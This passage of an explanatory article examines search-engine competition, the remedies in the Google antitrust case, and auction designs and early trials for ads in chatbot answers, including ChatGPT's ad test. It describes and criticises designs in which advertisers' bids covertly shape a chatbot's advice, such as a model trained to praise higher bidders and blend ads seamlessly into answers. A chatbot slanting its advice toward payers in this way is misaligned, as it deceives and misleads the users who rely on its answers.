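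On the same numbers, if showing more ads lowered satisfaction from 70% to 60% and raised revenue per search by a further 5%, the engine with an equal rival would lose about 9% of its revenue. The preinstalled engine would gain about 1.5%, and an engine with no rival would gain about 4%. The results could differ this way even if all three had identical data on how much their users dislike the ads.

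### Why a second search engine may not be enough

Competition doesn't guarantee that users benefit. Suppose 70% of the people who type an ambiguous query want one page and 30% want another, and nobody looks past the first result. A single engine that tries to satisfy the most people shows the more popular page and satisfies 70%. Two engines could satisfy everyone if each showed a different page and people learned which to use.

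Kempe and Lucier show that this may not happen if users choose engines in proportion to their chances of success and β is 1. If one engine never shows the less popular page, the other can attract everyone who wants that page by showing it occasionally. Both engines end up choosing at random, showing the more popular page 70% of the time and the less popular one 30%. As a result, 58% of users get what they want (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), fewer than with the single engine.

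The cause is how users respond to better results. Under this rule, an engine gains most from its first small improvement for any group of users, so it has an incentive to satisfy everyone some of the time. If users instead stay until a search fails, the gains grow as the engine improves. An engine that fails one search in a hundred keeps a user ten times as long as one that fails one in ten. Engines then benefit from serving some users very well, and Kempe and Lucier prove that competition in this case satisfies at least half as many people as the best possible arrangement would.

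The bad outcome doesn't require advertisers to pay only for views. With two engines and 10,000 possible pages, it can occur when a dissatisfied visitor is worth as little as 6% of a satisfied one. In the worst cases, the shortfall grows with the square root of the number of pages. Kempe and Lucier could not rule out that better outcomes exist alongside these when β is below 1.

Their model also leaves out the temptation that worried Gomes. They set β at 0 when advertisers pay only for clicks, reasoning that people click when the results and ads are relevant. But Bing earned more per user while its bug was making the results worse. During those few days, a dissatisfied user brought in more revenue than a satisfied one, which would put β above 1. An engine with no rivals would then earn more by disappointing people, and the risk of losing them would be its only reason not to.

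Similarly, the guarantee of at least half covers engines that choose which pages to show, but not engines that can also fill the page with ads. Proserpio and Wilbur note that a platform deciding how many ads to show has to allow for people who also use its rivals. This constraint is strongest where people already have accounts with two services and can compare them, and weakest where they use a service because it is their device's default or because their friends use it.

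### Making it easier to leave Google

The remedies in the Google case are meant to strengthen this check. Judge Mehta's *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, September 2025) prohibits exclusive contracts that make Google the search engine on phones and browsers, and requires Google to share some search data with competitors. In the model, ending exclusivity should make users more likely to try another engine, and the shared data should make that engine more likely to satisfy them.

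Google is still allowed to pay Apple to offer its search engine on iPhones, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026). The judge also rejected the government's request to force a sale of Chrome. As long as most people keep the search engine their phone came with, Google's position will remain close to the one in the last row of the table.

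For advertisers, the main change is that Google must publicly disclose material changes to its text-ad auctions. The judge intended this to make it harder for Google to raise prices by quietly adjusting the auction. F's owner might then learn why the price of a click had risen from $1 to $1.50. But disclosure doesn't reverse the increase, and F's owner can use the information only if there is somewhere else to advertise.

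Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice in January 2026. In *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case* (Mulholland, 2026), Google says that people use its search engine because they want to, and that Apple and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, feature it because it is the best. The Justice Department and a group of states followed on 3 February, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google's 'Home Run' in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026). The remedies took effect the same day, but MacRumors reported in May that Google had not yet had to share any data, because a technical committee still had to settle the licence terms, the privacy safeguards and which companies would qualify. Google also told the trial court that the government was demanding more than the judge had ordered, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

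The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026), filed on 21 October, defends the finding that Google has a monopoly in text ads. It also argues that the judge applied the wrong legal test when he declined to ban payments for default placement. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked the appeals court to hear the case as early as 9 December.

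## Ads in chatbot answers: auction designs and early trials

A search engine can put an ad beside the results without changing the results. A chatbot usually gives one answer in running text, so an ad either sits next to that text or becomes part of it. If the ad is part of the answer, an advertiser's payment can change the advice the user reads.

The publisher also has less data for estimating the harm to users. A search engine learns how people respond to an ad by showing it thousands of times, but an ad that a language model writes for one conversation may appear only once. OpenAI began showing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, so it has less than ten months of records for estimating that harm.

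Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) cites a forecast that AI search will grow from 0.7% of US search ad revenue to 13.6% in 2029.

### An auction between different answers

*Online Advertisements with LLMs* (Feizi, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) describes an early design for placing ads in the answers of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. In its example, a user asks how a computer's processor and memory work together. The model writes its ordinary answer, then a separate version for each competing ad. The version for a laptop ad keeps the explanation and adds a sentence praising how well that laptop combines processor and memory.

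Either the publisher or the advertiser could write these versions. The advertiser's would probably be more persuasive, but the advertiser would have to see the user's question and could add spam or illegal content. Feizi and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the advertiser supplies a document about its product and the publisher's model does the writing.

The advertiser then needs a way to bid. It can choose keywords and a price in advance, as on a search engine, or its software can read the finished version of the answer and decide what that version is worth. A laptop maker might offer less for a clumsy mention that makes its brand look bad. But bidding on finished text again reveals the conversation to advertisers, and it delays the answer. The publisher and advertiser could instead agree in advance that a bid will fall automatically the more a version differs from the original answer.

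For each version, the publisher predicts the click probability and a satisfaction rate, the chance that the user will be satisfied with the answer. The auction combines both with the bid and picks the version with the highest score. Feizi and colleagues leave the formula open. One possibility, which resembles the user-cost charge, is:

score = bid × click probability − w × (satisfaction with the original answer − satisfaction with the version carrying the ad)

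Here w is the amount a satisfied user is worth to the publisher. These invented figures show how much depends on it:

| Version | Bid per click | Click probability | Satisfaction | Score if w = 0 | Score if w = $0.20 | Score if w = $1.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ad | – | – | 90% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Laptop | $2 | 3% | 85% | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.015 |
| Share-trading course | $8 | 1% | 70% | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.22 |

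If the publisher ignores satisfaction, the trading course wins and pays $6 a click, or 6 cents a view. If the publisher values each satisfied user at 20 cents, the laptop wins and pays $1.67 a click, or 5 cents a view. With a reserve of zero, once this value, w, passes $1.20, the user gets the original answer because neither ad is worth its harm to satisfaction.

Feizi and colleagues argue that satisfaction matters more in chatbot answers than in search, where ads affect users mainly through their number and position. They describe the publisher's main goal as long-term revenue, which would set w to the value of keeping the user. They also mention that the auction could count the user's own benefit, which could lead to a larger w and fewer ads.

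### Estimating satisfaction without a history

The satisfaction rate is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. Feizi and colleagues suggest treating the original answer as the best possible one and measuring how far each version departs from it. The measure could compare either the meanings of the two texts or the probabilities the model assigns to them.

This would catch an ad that spoils a good explanation, but it could miss a more serious harm. Suppose a user asks for a reliable used car and the model replaces one make with an advertiser's. Only a word or two has changed, so the estimated harm is small, yet the user may buy the wrong car. A clearly labeled ad paragraph at the end of the answer changes far more of the text but probably does less harm.

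The publisher could also learn from users' behaviour, such as whether they ask the chatbot to regenerate an answer. Feizi and colleagues point out that this would account for ads that improve an answer. But users who don't realise an ad has changed the advice have no reason to ask for another answer. The paper contains no experiments, so the size of these errors is unknown.

### Selling a place or selling influence

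Writing a version of the answer for every ad takes a lot of computation. With 50 eligible ads, the model would write 50 extra answers and the publisher would discard 49. *LERA* (2026) therefore distinguishes designs that run the auction after the model writes a candidate answer from those that run it before the final answer exists.

Hajiaghayi and colleagues proposed one of the less computationally demanding designs in 2024. It divides the answer into segments, such as paragraphs, and holds an auction for each. The auction picks an ad based on its bid, click probability and relevance to the query, and the model then writes the segment using that ad as input. *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles* (2026) groups this with designs that treat an ad as a unit within the response, which keeps at least some separation between the ad and the rest of the text.

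Other designs sell advertisers influence over the answer's wording. In one by Dubey and colleagues, the auction gives higher bidders more prominence, and the publisher instructs the model to write accordingly. *LLM-Auction* (2025) trains the model to take bids into account. After training, the model put an ad for vitamin B12 into an answer about nutrition, blended ads more smoothly into the text, and gave higher bidders more prominent and favourable positions. The paper presents all three changes as improvements. Users probably benefit from more relevant ads, but they have no obvious reason to want higher bidders praised more.

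A user might ask a chatbot which of three laptops is best for editing video. A publisher that sells one paragraph of the answer can label it, charge for the harm it does and leave it out if the harm is too great, but if bids shape the whole comparison, there is no separate item to label or remove.

Most of these designs have no data from real users. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) uses a language model to score each answer from 1 to 5 on how willing a user would be to click. The model also scores how well the ad fits the answer, and gives full marks only if the ad is "seamlessly integrated into the response". The researchers found that the model's scores were often ambiguous. Even accurate scores for single answers would not measure ads blindness, because users learn to ignore ads over many exposures.

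### How ChatGPT chooses its ads

According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company began a US test on 9 February 2026 with logged-in adults on its Free and low-cost Go plans. Each ad is labelled and appears below the answer rather than inside it. OpenAI does not show ads to people it believes are under 18, or near topics such as health, mental health and politics. Free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

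EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI selects ads for ChatGPT. One system turns the conversation into search queries to find matching ads, while a language model suggests candidates based on the conversation. Further checks cover relevance, likely engagement, OpenAI's rules and the advertiser's budget. An auction then sets the position and price. A last check can block an unsuitable ad, and a different model writes a neutral introduction to the ad. These steps run separately from the system that writes the answer, so a fault in the ad system does not delay the reply.

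OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction" that aims to maximise both advertiser and user value. To maximise both, the publisher has to decide how to weigh one against the other, and OpenAI does not give that weight. In February it had said that it would show the most relevant ad first when several advertisers matched a conversation, but because the auction also scores bids, a less relevant ad can win if its bid is high enough.

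The payment rule has also changed. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced in May that advertisers could bid per click, and the help page now recommends starting at $3 to $5. Advertisers can ask the system to look for likely buyers, but under its click-billing option they still pay for clicks, not sales. Payment per click made the deceptive ad E profitable in the earlier example, so the relevance checks matter more than they did when advertisers paid only for views.

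### Promises about the answers

OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. Axios reported that an OpenAI executive, Asad Awan, told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model". The claim is more believable because the ad system is separate from the model, but it still rests on the company's own description. Outsiders could check part of it by asking the same questions on free accounts with ads on and off.

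Such a check would miss any influence that reached all accounts. The conversation determines which ads are eligible, so a model that turned conversations to shopping more often would create more places for ads, even if no advertiser influenced the answers. OpenAI's promise not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT rules out one form of this influence. Reece (2026), a blogger, quoted the promise in January and replied that a company making money from ads will find it hard not to aim for more of them.

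OpenAI is under pressure to show more ads because it still earns little from them per user. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's finance chief, ad revenue was running at $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holiday season. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in October, with ads available in 89 countries. Even at the holiday rate, OpenAI earns about 21 cents per user per month, a fifteenth of what Facebook earned per user in early 2022. Many ChatGPT users see no ads, so the figure for those who do is higher, but OpenAI still has plenty of room to raise its ad load.

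OpenAI is already adding ad formats. In September it began testing Sponsored Agents, chatbots run on behalf of a business that people can talk to after clicking an ad, according to its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in October the company announced picture ads that appear while ChatGPT is making an image. A sponsored agent lets an advertiser shape the conversation, but only after the user has chosen to enter it.

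NYU Stern's *OpenAI’s New Business Model* questions whether a model can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions. The worry is reasonable, since a question about running shoes may come from someone with an eating disorder. OpenAI could address the worry by publishing how often its checks fail, which would be more useful than a list of forbidden topics.

### Google's AI search and Anthropic's refusal

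Google began earlier, in October 2024, by showing US phone users ads in AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above some search results. In May 2025 it extended these ads to desktop computers and started testing ads in AI Mode, its conversational version of search. It labels the ads as sponsored. Google has told investors that searches with AI Overviews earn money at about the same rate as other searches, but that rate doesn't measure whether users trust the summaries less.

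Two days before OpenAI announced its ad test on 16 January, Google said it had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app, according to *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (Goldman, 2026). Google has an advantage in measuring the harm from ads because it has decades of search data and experience running long experiments on ads blindness.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its chatbot, Claude, would carry no ads. It argued that people tell chatbots personal things, and that a company selling ads would have a reason to steer a conversation about poor sleep, for example, towards a purchase. It also rejected ads shown separately from the answer, because they would still reward the company for keeping people in the chat longer.

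That last argument follows from the revenue identity and applies to ChatGPT's design. But a subscription business can also gain from habitual use, as long as people keep paying. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business customers, so refusing ads cost it less than it would cost a company supporting a billion free users.

### Whether people notice, and whether they mind

*Ads that Talk Back* (2024) tested chatbots with and without personalised product ads woven into their replies on 179 people. Participants had trouble spotting the ads. With the GPT-4o version, they were about 19% more likely to view the advertised products and brands favourably than with any other version.

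Participants rated chatbots that served ads as more biased, more intrusive, less relevant and less trustworthy. Telling people about the advertising lowered their trust further and made them less inclined to follow the chatbot's suggestions. A publisher that labels its ads honestly may therefore lose more trust than one that doesn't, much as eBay's ads lost sales when eBay made their labels easier to see. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the study divided only 179 people among several versions, and the effects may not carry over to ads in a separate box below the answer.

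More participants asked the chatbot to change or remove the ads than clicked on the link that explained them. A chatbot's logs record such complaints in the user's own words, whereas the operator of a search engine has to guess why someone ignored an ad. A publisher that lacks click history could use the complaints to estimate each ad's user cost, although people who never notice an ad will not complain about it.

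The only published evidence on how ads affect trust in ChatGPT is one sentence in OpenAI's 26 March update, which reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics". The update also said that dismissal rates were low and that ads were becoming more relevant. OpenAI did not define the metrics, give figures or describe a comparison group. A low dismissal rate is weak evidence, because ignoring an ad takes less effort than dismissing it.

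The evidence on advertisers is more specific, but *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* gives results that OpenAI chose to publicise. WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less per new customer than its average for search ads. That figure relies on a method that credits sales to ads, and as at eBay, some of those customers might have come anyway. For the wellness brand Dose, a measurement firm found a statistically significant increase in sales and attributed 67% of the additional purchases to new customers. This comes closer to measuring the sales that ads cause, but it covers only one brand.

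MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reported less favorable data in August. ChatGPT's ads drew clicks at a reasonable rate, but some appeared in conversations on unrelated topics, and problems arose after users clicked. If that pattern is common, the relevance checks are letting through the kind of ad that led Google's users to stop clicking.

OpenAI made its statement about trust 45 days after the test began, and no public study appears to have tracked trust in a chatbot with ads for longer than that. Pandora's listeners took at least a year to react fully to extra ads, and ChatGPT's ads are too recent for anyone to have followed its users for that long. OpenAI could already publish how many free users accept fewer messages to avoid ads, which would be an early sign of how much the ads bother them.
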